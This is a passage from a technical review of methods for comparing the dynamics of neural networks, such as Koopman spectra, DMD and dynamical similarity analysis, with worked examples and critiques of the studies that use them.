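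Suppose one network has ten real eigenvalues spaced 0.01 apart, and a second has the same ten shifted by 0.009. No swap reduces the matching distance, so the result is 100 per cent. If the shift is 0.011, only two of the 1,024 possible shuffles preserve the distance, the one that swaps nothing and the one that swaps everything, so the result is about 0.2 per cent. Increasing the shift by just 0.002 therefore changes the result from no evidence of a difference to apparently overwhelming evidence.

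The test can also miss a substantial difference. For the two quadratic runs above, the closest matching of eigenvalues is 0.9 with 0.95 and 0.6 with 0.8, an average distance of 0.125. Every shuffle gives the same distance, so the result is 100 per cent, although the runs are not smoothly conjugate. A high percentage is therefore not evidence of equivalence, even if the eigenvalues are estimated perfectly.

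Redman and colleagues call the shuffle an imperfect baseline and say more work is needed to relate the size of the distance to differences in behaviour.

### Two optimisers with a known relationship

They first tried the method on online gradient descent and online mirror descent, which are related by the change of variable x = exp(u). Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the slope from u. The version of mirror descent they used updates 1/x instead:

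1/x → 1/x + ηf′(x).

They minimised tan x₁ + tan x₂ with a learning rate of 0.01, recording 100 steps from each of 25 starting points and adding four delays. Both algorithms gave only positive real eigenvalues, whereas the bisection method, which looks for a zero by repeatedly halving an interval, gave complex ones. The shuffle test reported earlier gave 25 per cent for the two related algorithms and zero when either was compared with bisection. The two also had similar spectra when minimising x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, which bisection can't handle because the function never changes sign.

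When all the eigenvalues are real, each overlap between neighbouring pairs halves the expected percentage. Two overlaps therefore give 25 per cent, and five are needed to get below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The two algorithms match exactly only in continuous time. At this learning rate, one step from x = 0.9 gives 0.8795 under mirror descent and 0.8793 under gradient descent, after converting u back to x. The starting points also differ, because Redman and colleagues spaced them evenly in x for one algorithm and in u for the other. The spectra overlapped despite these differences, which is encouraging.

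But the recordings cover only a small part of the path to the minimum. On the allowed interval, tan x is smallest at the boundary, x = 0.01. A mirror descent run starting at 0.1 reaches only about 0.091 in 100 steps and would need about 9,000 to reach the boundary. Mezić's theorem concerns the rates at which runs approach a stable fixed point, so it doesn't determine which eigenvalues to expect from such a short initial segment. Bisection is also easy to tell apart because its estimates jump back and forth. A more demanding test would compare runs of one algorithm at two learning rates.

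### Networks of different widths

Redman and colleagues next trained networks with a single hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units on MNIST, using 25 initialisations for each width. They trained each network for one epoch (1,000 updates) with stochastic gradient descent. The wider networks reached a lower loss, and the researchers tested whether their training dynamics also differed.

The spectra for widths 5 and 40 did not overlap, while those for widths 10 and 40 were much closer. The shuffle test gave 55 per cent for the first comparison and 81 per cent for the second. Redman and colleagues say that neither result is significant, but they treat the gap between the two results as support for a real difference between the narrow and wide networks. They also report Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the distances, with some p-values below 0.0001. These tests compare two samples of distances, so they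 can show that one pair of widths tends to be further apart than another, but they cannot show that the closer pair is equivalent.

They conclude that networks of width 5 and 40 have non-conjugate dynamics, and that the improvement from 10 to 40 units comes more from extra capacity than from different dynamics. Results were similar with GeLU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

The number of delays was 64 for width 5, 32 for width 10 and 8 for width 40, which kept the matrices about the same size. The eigenvalues of the narrowest networks therefore come from histories eight times as long as those used for the widest. Changing the number of delays can change the eigenvalues fitted to a single system, so we can't attribute the whole difference in eigenvalues to width.

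Redman and colleagues also compared the 25 networks of width 40, which differ only in seed. Some pairs had nearly identical spectra, and the distances between networks centred on values similar to those between widths 10 and 40. This comparison is a better baseline than the shuffle, and it supports the claim that widths 10 and 40 are hard to tell apart by this method. Their dynamics could still differ. The method may be unable to detect differences smaller than the variation between seeds, and ten modes of the output weights give little information about the first layer, which has nearly all the parameters.

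Strictly, networks of different widths cannot have conjugate training dynamics, because their states have different dimensions. A network of width 10 has about 8,000 parameters, while one of width 40 has about 32,000. Their dynamics could still be conjugate on some lower-dimensional set that training approaches, or the larger network's dynamics could be semi-conjugate to the smaller's. Showing either would require identifying the set or constructing the map.

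The closest thing to a replication is *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026), which supports an effect of width. Wang and colleagues adapted Redman and colleagues' code to networks of width 5, 40, 256 and 1,024, again with 25 seeds each. They used four delays at every width, which removes the problem of unequal histories, and tracked 19 quantiles of a distribution of measurements from the network instead of the weights. Distances between widths were visibly larger than distances between seeds of the same width, but they describe these results only in words, without giving the distances. They didn't include width 10, so Redman and colleagues' claim about widths 10 and 40 remains untested. They also found that switching between ReLU and GeLU had a larger effect at width 40 than at width 256, although neither effect stood out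 in the shuffle test.

### Windows within a single run

Redman and colleagues also looked for changes during training in two convolutional networks, LeNet on MNIST and the deeper ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They divided the first epoch into windows of 100 updates, fitted DMD to each window with eight delays and ten modes, and measured distances between windows. They used three seeds for each architecture, with ten slightly perturbed copies of each seed.

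In both LeNet and ResNet-20, the first 100 updates had the most distinctive spectrum, and the spectra became similar after about 700. This agrees with transitions that Frankle, Schwab and Morcos found in 2020 using losses, gradient sizes and similar measures. ResNet-20's spectrum changed more than LeNet's between updates 100 and 700.

Redman and colleagues interpret such changes as training moving from one equivalence class to another. But a system with an unchanging update rule has a single Koopman operator on a given space of observables, and therefore a single spectrum. If two windows give different eigenvalues, either the update rule or the quality of the approximation has changed.

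The polynomial example shows how much the approximation alone can vary. Its rule is x₁ → 0.9 x₁ and x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁², and we start from (1, 0) as before. Fitting plain DMD to three consecutive states always gives 0.9 as one eigenvalue. The other depends on where the window starts:

| First step in the window | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvalue | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.05 | −6.3 | 1.37 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

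All these values come from one noiseless run of one fixed rule. The fits at steps 4 and 5 suggest growth, although the eigenvalues that govern x₂ are 0.5 and 0.81. The fitted values vary because the dictionary lacks the observable x₁². A fit with 100 updates and ten perturbed copies should be more stable than these fits to three states, but a real network's dictionary will also lack observables.

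The update rule may well have changed too. Redman and colleagues trained both networks with Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. At Adam's default setting, this average takes on the order of 1,000 updates to reach its full length, which is longer than the period in which they saw the spectra change. The recorded weights don't include this average, so some of the early change in the spectra could come from the average still building up.

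Windowed spectra can still help locate periods when something changes. An analyst can use them this way without knowing whether the eigenvalues are exact, as long as every window uses the same settings.

The comparison between the two architectures produced the clearest shuffle results of the neural-network experiments. For the first four windows, only 2, 2, 0 and 4 per cent of shuffles matched the true distance, and Redman and colleagues conclude that the exact training dynamics are specific to the architecture. However, the networks also learned from different datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the images. Training both networks on CIFAR-10 would have been more informative.

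They also fitted one spectrum per epoch for 20 epochs. In both networks, the spectra of neighbouring epochs became steadily more alike, especially from epoch 13. We should expect this from almost any run that slows down, because weights that barely move give eigenvalues close to 1. For the same reason, two unrelated networks could have similar spectra late in training, even if their remaining movement had very different timescales.

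### Transformers that grok

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples early but its accuracy on new examples stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. Grokking often appears in small transformers trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a third. Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark found that keeping the overall size of the weights small and constant removes the delay.

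Redman and colleagues compared one-layer transformers trained with and without this constraint, using 20 seeds for each. The output layer has more than 65,000 weights, so they reduced the trajectories to ten principal components before adding 32 delays. They analysed only the first 100 updates, when the test losses were still similar. A difference between the spectra would have been unsurprising later in training, when the unconstrained networks fit the training data and their weights change very little.

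The constrained transformers had a pair of complex eigenvalues on the unit circle, while the unconstrained ones had a pair outside it. Redman and colleagues conclude that the dynamics are not conjugate and that the constraint probably makes training more stable. To check whether the eigenvalue difference came from the training loss, they extended the constrained runs to 200 updates. This brought the losses closer together, but the eigenvalue difference remained. They report neither a shuffle test nor distances between seeds for the transformers, so we have no baseline for judging the size of the gap.

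An eigenvalue outside the unit circle over 100 updates need not mean that training is unstable in the long run. Consider gradient descent on a single weight with the loss w³/3 − w²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1:

w → w + 0.1w(1 − w).

Starting from 0.001, the weight grows by almost 10 per cent per step, and a fit to the first 20 steps gives an eigenvalue of about 1.1. The weight later converges to the minimum at 1, and near there its distance from the minimum is multiplied by about 0.9 at each step. Both numbers accurately describe parts of the same run, with 1.1 applying near the unstable point it leaves and 0.9 near the stable point it reaches. Mezić's theorem concerns the 0.9, and the first 20 steps contain almost no information about it.

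The fitted growth can't continue in any run that converges. A mode with eigenvalue 1.01 grows 2.7-fold in 100 updates, but would grow about 10⁴³-fold in 10,000. Eigenvalues outside the unit circle might still usefully describe early training if they recur across seeds and in neighbouring windows.

The difference may also have nothing to do with grokking. Holding the weight norm constant changes the update rule, which could alter the spectra even if it had no effect on generalisation. A better test would be to use a single training rule under which some seeds grok early and others late, and check whether their spectra differ early in training.

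### Predicting grokking from a poor fit

Redman and colleagues suggest that early spectra might be used to predict grokking. Wang, Ying and Kanamori tried to do this with DMD, but their main signal was the fit error rather than the eigenvalues. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. At regular intervals, they recorded the log-probability the network assigned to the correct answer for each of 100 fixed training examples. They built the state from 19 quantiles of these values and their delayed copies, then fitted DMD to windows of 500 updates.

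The reconstruction error of the trajectory tended to rise around the transition to generalisation. Wang, Ying and Kanamori advise against interpreting the eigenvalues when this error is high, because the linear model then describes the data poorly. Spectra are therefore least reliable around this transition, the part of training of most interest here. Wang, Ying and Kanamori also warn that non-normality can make the eigenvalues unstable.

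The high-error windows seem to be sensitive periods. Perturbing the weights by 1 per cent in such a window changed test accuracy over the next 1,000 updates about three times as much as the same perturbation in a low-error window. This result comes from only nine runs, four perturbed in a high-error window and five in a low-error one.

The error was less convincing as a warning signal. Of 17 runs with new seeds, five grokked. The alarm went off before the transition in four of them, with a median lead of 1,068 updates, but it also went off in six of the 12 runs that did not grok. On a different set of seeds, the same rule raised no alarms. Halving the learning rate each time the alarm went off did not reliably speed up grokking, and one run in ten failed to grok.

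Wang, Ying and Kanamori also compared the DMD error with the weight norm, which measures the total size of the weights. They scored each signal by how often its highest value in a run that grokked exceeded its highest value in a run that did not, so chance is 0.5. The weight norm scored 0.98 and the DMD error scored 0.41. Redman and colleagues' two groups of transformers differ in weight norm by design, so a spectral method for predicting grokking would need to add information beyond the weight norm, which is much simpler to measure.

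## How are the activations of recurrent networks compared?

Researchers who compare two trained recurrent networks usually run them on the same inputs and compare the shapes of the recorded activity. Procrustes analysis, for instance, arranges each recording as a matrix with one column per time point and looks for the rotation or reflection C that brings the two closest together:

min over C of ‖X − CY‖.

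Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another popular measure, compares the similarities between pairs of time points in one recording with those in the other. Both measures ignore the order of the states, so shuffling the time points of both recordings in the same way doesn't change the results.

### Same path, different dynamics

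Consider two networks of one unit each, both starting at 0. At step k they update by

x → x + 0.1
x → 0.9x + 0.1 + 0.01k.

Suppose two recurrent units both pass through activations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Their paths are identical, so comparing them can't distinguish the units. But the first unit keeps whatever it receives, while the second loses a tenth of its activation at every step and a growing input makes up the loss. If noise pushes both units off the path, the first stays off by the same amount, while the second halves its deviation in about seven steps. This difference is visible in the fluctuations of single trials but disappears when we average over trials.

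It is just as easy to mistake equivalent dynamics for different ones. A smooth relabelling of states can bend a straight path into a curve or stretch part of it, which changes the geometry but leaves the dynamics equivalent.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), proposed comparing fitted operators instead of shapes. Their method, dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), has four steps:

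1. Stack each activation vector with a chosen number of earlier ones, as in Hankel DMD.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of the stacked data, keep the r leading directions, and rescale the data to have equal size along each. This rescaling is called whitening.
3. Fit by least squares the r × r matrix A that maps these coordinates at one time step to the next.
4. Do the same for the second network, with the same r, and find the orthogonal matrix C that best aligns the two fitted matrices.

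The score is the mismatch that remains:

d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.

C appears on both sides because a change of basis affects both the matrix's input and output vectors. No formula gives the best C, so Ostrow and colleagues search for it by gradient descent, which levelled off after about 200 iterations. They also use a version of the measure that gives an angle between 0 and π and is unaffected by the overall size of the matrices.

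The score doesn't depend on how we number the units, and the networks can differ in size. Without truncation, whitening also removes the effect of any invertible linear transformation of the activations, because two whitened recordings of the same trajectories differ only by a rotation or reflection. With truncation this holds only approximately, since rescaling some units can change which r directions are kept.

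DSA ignores only orthogonal changes of basis between the fitted matrices. The matrices (0.9, 1; 0, 0.5) and (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) have the same two eigenvalues and are similar, but the DSA distance between them is 0.85. For symmetric matrices, the distance depends only on the eigenvalues, and the best alignment matches them in order of size. Ostrow and colleagues prove that in special cases DSA reduces to a Wasserstein distance between spectra, like the one Redman and colleagues used for training runs. Ostrow and colleagues describe the DSA score as measuring how far two systems are from being conjugate, but Godara and colleagues dispute this interpretation.

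*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) notes that the delays must be long enough to capture the nonlinear dynamics, which can be difficult in practice. Ostrow and colleagues suggest choosing the number of delays and the rank by how well the fitted model predicts the data.

### The original tests

In a first check, Ostrow and colleagues compared two networks trained to produce sine waves, one a plain recurrent network and the other a gated one. The networks scored as very similar under DSA with delay embedding, but not under DSA without delays or Procrustes on delay-embedded data.

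In their main test of different geometry, Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the three-bit flip-flop task, varying the architecture, activation function, learning rate and seed. Each network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and must keep outputting the last pulse on each. Earlier work had found that networks solve this task with eight stable fixed points at the corners of a distorted cube. The DSA fits used 75 delays and rank 100. A linear classifier could identify a network's architecture and activation function with high accuracy from the Procrustes distances, but did little better than chance from the DSA distances, which were close to zero.

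That result is correct if the networks really are equivalent, but an insensitive measure would also produce it. All 240 networks received the same 64 input sequences, and the fit has no input term, so the shared inputs may explain some of the agreement. The fitted matrices can only approximate the eight fixed points, because of the limit Liu and colleagues proved for systems with several attractors.

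For the converse case, Ostrow and colleagues compared three models of decision-making that accumulate evidence differently. One has two stable states, another has a line of stable states, and the third has a single stable state to which it leaks back. As in the one-unit example, adjusting the inputs made the average trajectories of all three indistinguishable. With 100 noisy networks of each type and 200 trajectories from each, a classifier using DSA distances identified the type almost perfectly.

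Procrustes could not separate the types, but it was given only the averages, which the design had made alike. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* shows that stochastic shape metrics, which are geometric measures that compare both the mean and the fluctuations around it, can also distinguish noisy recurrent dynamics, although they do not explicitly account for time. So part of DSA's advantage in this test came from using single trials. The 2024 optimal transport paper gives an example in which comparing average trajectories fails, as does comparing the noise at each moment separately, but a distance that takes the order of events into account succeeds.

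Ostrow and colleagues ran two further tests on a ring attractor, a network whose stable states form a closed loop and which neuroscientists use to model the sense of head direction. They first passed every unit's activation through an increasingly steep sigmoid, which bends the ring but only relabels its states, because the sigmoid is invertible. The DSA angle stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while the Procrustes distance grew. They then removed units at one end to turn the ring into a line, and compared every version with the shortest, most nearly straight line. The DSA angle was near zero for most of the range and jumped to almost π/2 as the ring closed. The jump began slightly before the loop was complete, which they attribute to noise.

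They also used DSA to compare how convolutional networks learn, computing distances from 21 summary statistics of weights and activations recorded during training. A linear classifier on these distances identified with 88.5 per cent accuracy which of four learning rules had trained a network. An earlier classifier had reached about 55 per cent on the same data. Accuracy averaged 81 per cent over many choices of delay and rank, so the result doesn't depend on one particular setting.

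### Dynamics that combine during learning

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested DSA on networks whose similarity to one another could be predicted from earlier research. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo had shown that a network trained on a compound task combines the dynamics of the subtasks. For example, a task that requires comparing two stimuli, waiting, and then choosing the weaker one combines a delay task with a reversed choice.

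Guilhot and colleagues trained reference networks directly on such a task and compared them with networks that had first learned all of the subtasks, networks that had first learned only a few, and untrained networks. In the partly pretrained group, only the input weights could change afterwards, so the recurrent weights could not acquire the missing dynamics. Each group had 72 networks, and every comparison paired networks with the same hyperparameters. The untrained group should be furthest from the reference networks, followed by the partly pretrained group and then the fully pretrained one. Unlike CKA and Procrustes, DSA gave this order.

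DSA distinguished networks with no overlap in training from those with partial overlap, and partial overlap from full, but it didn't distinguish networks that shared one subtask from those that shared two. Across 3,456 pairs of networks at different stages of training, pairs with more dissimilar dynamics tended to have a larger gap in task accuracy. This relationship explained only 12 per cent of the variance, but neither CKA nor Procrustes showed the expected pattern.

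In a simpler test, Guilhot and colleagues added different noise to two copies of a chaotic trajectory and then reduced the noise, which should barely change a good measure's score. The DSA score changed by 0.017, compared with 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA, an advantage they call "very slight". But the DSA score also stayed furthest from zero, even though the underlying trajectory was the same. A low DSA score is therefore easier to interpret next to other DSA scores than on its own.

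Guilhot and colleagues also trained 64 networks per group with Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture. Most trained networks had hidden-state dynamics much like those of untrained ones. The clear exception was the group that could learn only through its input weights. They suggest that Mamba's recurrent part is rich enough to use untrained on simple tasks, with most of the learning happening in later layers. They describe this as exploratory. The dynamics may instead have looked similar because the task inputs, which all the groups shared, dominated a fit that had no term for them.

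### Do independently trained networks find the same solution?

The flip-flop networks all learned much the same solution, but networks trained on some other simple tasks learn different ones. *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* trained networks of 100 units to report whether the sum of three integers was divisible by 3. Each integer was 0, 1 or 2 and was presented as a brief pulse at a random time. The study trained 90 networks, five seeds for each of 18 combinations of activation function, time constant and noise level, and mapped them by the DSA distances between them.

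Some networks learned a phase code. Their activity runs round a cycle, and each integer shifts it forward or back by a nearly constant amount, whenever the pulse arrives. By the end of a trial the phase falls into one of three clusters, one for each remainder. Other networks solved the task differently:

- One had fixed points at the corners of a hexagon, and the pulses moved it from corner to corner in a clockwise sequence.
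- Another had fixed points in a grid, and each integer moved the state in its own direction across the grid.
- A third oscillated quickly along a star-shaped path and ended in nine clusters instead of three.
- A fourth arranged its attractors along a line and moved along it with each pulse.

A network that rests at fixed points is not conjugate to one that keeps cycling, so at least some of these differences are not only geometric. The phase code fell in a separate region of the DSA map, but identifying the mechanisms required plots of the activity and of its response to pulses, since a large DSA distance alone doesn't show how two networks differ. Because the networks differed in hyperparameters as well as seeds, the map also can't show how much of the variety comes from initialisation.

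*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical hyperparameters reached qualitatively different solutions on several tasks. The solutions fell into a handful of classes, and a network's activity on the trained stimuli partly predicted its class. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports that several internal structures emerged for the same task and loss function. The relative independence of the units producing the slowest rhythm was largely consistent across training runs, and only repeated training could distinguish this feature from those that were not.

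Researchers have not settled why some tasks produce more varied solutions than others. The modular arithmetic study cites work suggesting that harder tasks allow less variety, but it also notes that the flip-flop task is simpler than its own task and still produces uniform solutions.

Networks trained on the same task may reach similar solutions because the training method is biased towards them, even if the task permits others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each if a linear model could predict its activity from that of earlier networks. On every task tested, this produced networks that held information in constantly changing activity instead of the usual fixed points and slowly changing states. Some performed better than the standard solution under difficult conditions outside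 the training distribution.

### Separating the network from its input

Most recurrent networks receive input while they compute, and a fitted operator can absorb it. Suppose a single unit follows x → 0.5x + u, and the stimulus u drifts, with each value equal to 0.9 times the last plus fresh noise. The best prediction of the next activation from the last two is then

xₖ₊₁ ≈ 1.4xₖ − 0.45xₖ₋₁.

With one delay and enough data, DMD therefore returns the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9, but only the 0.5 belongs to the network. A different network driven by the same stimulus would share the 0.9, and the same network driven by a slower stimulus would seem to have changed. Adding delays doesn't help, because past activations carry information about the stimulus.

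Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, deal with this by fitting a matrix A for the recurrent dynamics and a matrix B for the effect of the input, as in DMD with control. For each network they then form

K = (B, AB, A²B, …).

The block AⁱB is the network's response to an input pulse i steps after the pulse arrives. The combined score is the smallest value of ‖CK₁ − K₂‖² over orthogonal matrices C. Finding it is an ordinary Procrustes problem with a direct solution, so it needs no gradient descent. One can then use the best C to compare the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately. A recurrent mode that no input excites adds nothing to K, so it does not affect the combined score.

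Estimating B is harder when the recording covers only some of the units. An input to an unrecorded unit may affect a recorded one a few steps later, and the regression then fails to separate the network's internal dynamics from the input's direct effect. Huang and colleagues use a subspace method from control engineering, which first projects future observations onto past observations and inputs, then fits A and B.

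They tested it on four simulated networks, which combined two choices of A with two of B. Each network had 20 dimensions, of which they recorded only two, and ran four times with different inputs. The table gives silhouette scores for one set of simulations, where 1 means that the runs form perfectly separate groups and values near 0 mean that the groups overlap.

| Fitting method | Grouping by recurrent dynamics | Grouping by input response |
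|---|---|---|
| DMD with delays, as in DSA | 0.60 | not available |
| DMD with control | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMD with control | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The subspace method also gave the best separation across 100 repetitions with new random networks. Simply adding an input term (second row) barely improved the recurrent comparison and gave a poor estimate of the input response.

The true input is often unknown in brain recordings, so Huang and colleagues tested substitutes. In networks trained to control reaching movements, the choice of substitute hardly affected the distances between recurrent dynamics. Even random numbers gave distances that correlated strongly with those from the true input. They interpret this as robustness, but it also suggests that correcting for the input made little difference to the recurrent comparison in these networks. The comparison of input responses, however,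 required a substitute that resembled the true input.

They mainly apply their method to simulated flies that learn by reinforcement to follow an odour plume to its source. They trained 15 networks and compared the best five, which succeeded in 20 to 65 per cent of episodes, with five that never succeeded. The successful networks responded to inputs in similar ways, while the unsuccessful ones differed from them and from each other. The input also reached more dimensions of activity in the successful networks. The two groups' recurrent dynamics did not differ significantly, though with only five networks per group the comparison could have missed a real difference. However, a comparison without an input term could not have shown that the difference they did find was in the responses to input.

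Huang and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from rats deciding which side more clicks had come from. The neural activity became less responsive to input after the rat had apparently decided. A standard measure of how strongly inputs can move the neural state fell by a median of 48 per cent.

The method assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may miss inputs that change the strength of recurrent connections. Like plain DMD with control, it also works poorly when the input is a linear function of the state. This is a concern in reinforcement learning, where a network's actions affect what it observes next. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026), which compares networks with fixed random recurrent weights, treats the previous action and reward as inputs alongside the current observation. If the action depends on the network's earlier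 state, the method may attribute some of the network's recurrent dynamics to the input matrix B.

### Comparing many networks

Measuring variation across seeds and tasks takes many comparisons. The 240 flip-flop networks form 28,680 pairs. Ostrow and colleagues report that one comparison takes from 30 seconds to a few minutes on a graphics processor, so even at 30 seconds each, comparing every pair on one processor would take about ten days.

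In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) reduce the computing time by choosing the rank automatically and replacing the search for C with one of three faster algorithms. To choose the rank, they discard singular values below a threshold derived from the behaviour of random matrices. The most reliable of the three algorithms, Landing, lets C become slightly non-orthogonal but continually pulls it back towards orthogonality. On the two ring attractor tests, all three versions gave results like those of the original DSA. The paper reports a speed-up of about 15 times for both tests in its results section, but at least 150 times for the bent ring in its discussion. A 15-fold speed-up would cut the ten days to 16 hours.

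The algorithms differ more on problems where the correct answer is known. Behrad and colleagues generated pairs of matrices with 2 to 256 rows that an orthogonal change of basis aligns exactly, so the true distance is zero. Landing found a distance of nearly zero much more often than the original DSA did. The other two algorithms rarely found one for matrices with more than two rows, and one of them was also slower than the original on large matrices. All the test matrices were symmetric, which makes the problem easy because sorting the eigenvalues gives the distance without any search. Matrices fitted to recurrent networks are rarely symmetric, so the accuracy on real comparisons could be lower.

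The automatically chosen rank may also be unreliable. When Behrad and colleagues added increasing noise to recordings of the same ring, the chosen rank was 156, 174, 68 and then 29. They note that the rule tends to overestimate the rank when there is very little noise. It may therefore be least reliable for artificial networks, whose recorded activations are nearly noise-free.

A quicker alternative is to fit each network with kernel DMD and compare only the eigenvalues, using a Wasserstein distance. In the test that turns a ring into a line, this comparison was less sensitive than the fast versions of DSA and got worse as noise increased. Behrad and colleagues also constructed two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. The fast DSA methods separated simulations of the two systems, but the eigenvalue comparison struggled to. However, if the shared eigenvalues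 are distinct, the linear parts of the two systems are related by a change of basis, so a researcher looking for conjugacy might not want to separate the systems.

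## Does the distance between fitted operators establish equivalence?

DSA and eigenvalue matching can give opposite answers about the same pair of matrices. Suppose that the matrices fitted to two networks are

A₁ = (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) and A₂ = (0.9, 5; 0, 0.5).

A₁ and A₂ both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so their spectral distance is zero. They are also linearly conjugate, because if (x₁, x₂) evolves under A₂, then (x₁ + 12.5x₂, x₂) evolves under A₁. DSA can't find this change of coordinates because it considers only orthogonal ones, which leave a matrix's Frobenius norm unchanged. A₁ and A₂ have norms of 1.03 and 5.10, so no orthogonal change of coordinates can make them equal, and the best alignment leaves a distance of 4.81.

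In July 2026, Godara and colleagues argued that this problem is general. They say orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy, so neither a small nor a large DSA distance shows whether two systems are equivalent.

### What a relabelling does to observables

Let h be a conjugacy from a system f to a system g, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). It turns any observable v of the second system into an observable of the first, by relabelling the state before measuring it:

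(C_h v)(x) = v(h(x)).

C_h is the composition operator of h. Stack the first system's dictionary in a column Φ(x) and the second's in Ψ(y), and suppose that both are closed under the dynamics, with Koopman matrices F and G. If the matrix P expresses the relabelled observables in terms of the first dictionary, so that Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x), then

PF = GP.

*Data-Driven Operator Theoretic Methods for Phase Space Learning and Analysis* (2021) uses the special case in which one system's dictionary is the other's composed with h. P is then the identity and the two matrices are equal, but choosing the dictionaries this way requires already knowing h.

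DSA also looks for a matrix that aligns F and G. Conjugacy maps become linear in the high-dimensional space, and Huang and colleagues explain the approach by saying that this makes them easier to find. However, most linear maps between observables don't come from any relabelling of states.

A composition operator relabels states, so it must also preserve products of observables. For h(x) = 2x and the observables 1, x and x², P is diagonal with entries 1, 2 and 4. The third entry must be the square of the second, and the first must be 1 because relabelling leaves constants unchanged. An orthogonal matrix need not obey either rule. Godara and colleagues give the example of swapping a constant function with a multiple of x. The swap preserves lengths and angles, but no relabelling can turn a constant function into one that varies.

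DSA can therefore give a distance of zero between systems that are not conjugate. The earlier maps x → 0.5x on a line and (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.25y) on a plane are not conjugate, but fitting the first with x and x² and the second with x and y gives the same diagonal matrix, so the DSA distance between them is zero. A complete dictionary would distinguish these two maps, but not the Bernoulli shifts, whose full operators are equivalent.

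DSA is also too restrictive, because P is often not orthogonal. With complete, orthonormal dictionaries, P is orthogonal exactly when h preserves the measure. This means that h maps the distribution of states that defines lengths and angles in the first system to the corresponding distribution in the second. If both systems use ordinary length on the line as the measure, the reflection h(x) = −x preserves it, but h(x) = 2x does not. Most smooth relabellings also fail to preserve the measure, because they stretch some regions and compress others.

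### When the orthogonal search is enough

How much this second objection matters depends on the distribution used. DSA whitens each recording, which makes its coordinates orthonormal under the distribution of recorded states. If every state in one recording is the relabelled counterpart of a state in the other, h preserves the recorded distributions. P is then orthogonal, provided that the two dictionaries also span corresponding observables.

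For the two matrices above, whitening without truncation reduces the DSA distance to zero if the second recording is exactly the first one in the other coordinates. If instead each system runs separately, driven by independent noise of equal strength in both of its own coordinates, whitening leaves A₁ unchanged and shrinks the entry 5 in A₂ to about 0.38. The distance then falls from 4.81 to 0.29.

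Networks trained from different seeds are closer to the second case. Even if they receive the same inputs, their recorded states need not correspond under a relabelling. Delay embedding adds another mismatch, because the delayed values of x and those of h(x) generally span different sets of observables. Truncation then selects directions separately for each network. Behrad and colleagues assume that an approximately orthogonal transformation can align the operators of equivalent systems, which is reasonable only when these mismatches are small.

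### What eigenvalue matching gains and loses

Matching eigenvalues avoids the orthogonality problem because any invertible change of basis preserves them, and it needs no iterative search. The table compares the two measures on the raw matrices, without whitening.

| Pair of systems | Smoothly conjugate? | Spectral distance | DSA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | Yes | 0 | 4.81 |
| A₁ and (0.9, 0; 0, 0.6) | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
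| The line and plane maps above | No | 0 | 0 |

DSA gives the conjugate pair by far the largest distance. Eigenvalue matching orders the first two pairs correctly, but neither measure detects the difference in the third.

Eigenvalue matching misses the temporary growth that A₂ produces. Starting from (0, 1), the first coordinate of the second system rises to 5, 7 and then 7.55 before it starts to decay. The first system doesn't grow from any starting point. If the goal is to compare how much two networks amplify a disturbance, DSA correctly separates these systems. Mezić notes that the Koopman operator of a dissipative system is typically non-normal, so DSA and eigenvalue matching should often disagree about networks that settle to a stable state.

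One could also keep DSA's formula and search over all invertible matrices. Ostrow and colleagues suggest this for anyone who only wants to identify conjugacy, and they say that it gives up the properties of a metric. The distance between A₁ and A₂ then becomes zero, as it should. But the distance between 0.9 times the identity and (0.9, 1; 0, 0.9) depends on which matrix is transformed. If it is the second, the distance is zero, because rescaling the coordinates makes the off-diagonal entry as small as we like. If it is the first, the distance is 1, because no change of basis alters a multiple of the identity. The unrestricted distance is therefore asymmetric, and in one direction it can be zero for matrices with different Jordan structures.

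Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, had already objected that DSA can't guarantee a zero distance for conjugate systems. He proposes expressing each system in its Koopman eigenfunctions before searching for an alignment. For conjugate systems, A₁ and A₂ are then diagonal and identical, so a search over unitary matrices (the complex counterpart of orthogonal ones) is consistent with conjugacy. He also requires the alignment to carry one system's recorded trajectories onto the other's. When two systems aren't conjugate, the best alignment for the operators may not be the best for the trajectories, and his measures account for the whole trade-off between the two.

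The trajectory condition adds information that eigenvalues don't contain. But Glaz represents the relabelling by an arbitrary invertible matrix acting on the observables, so his method doesn't require the alignment to preserve products of observables either. It addresses the risk of the comparison being too restrictive more directly than the risk of it being too permissive.
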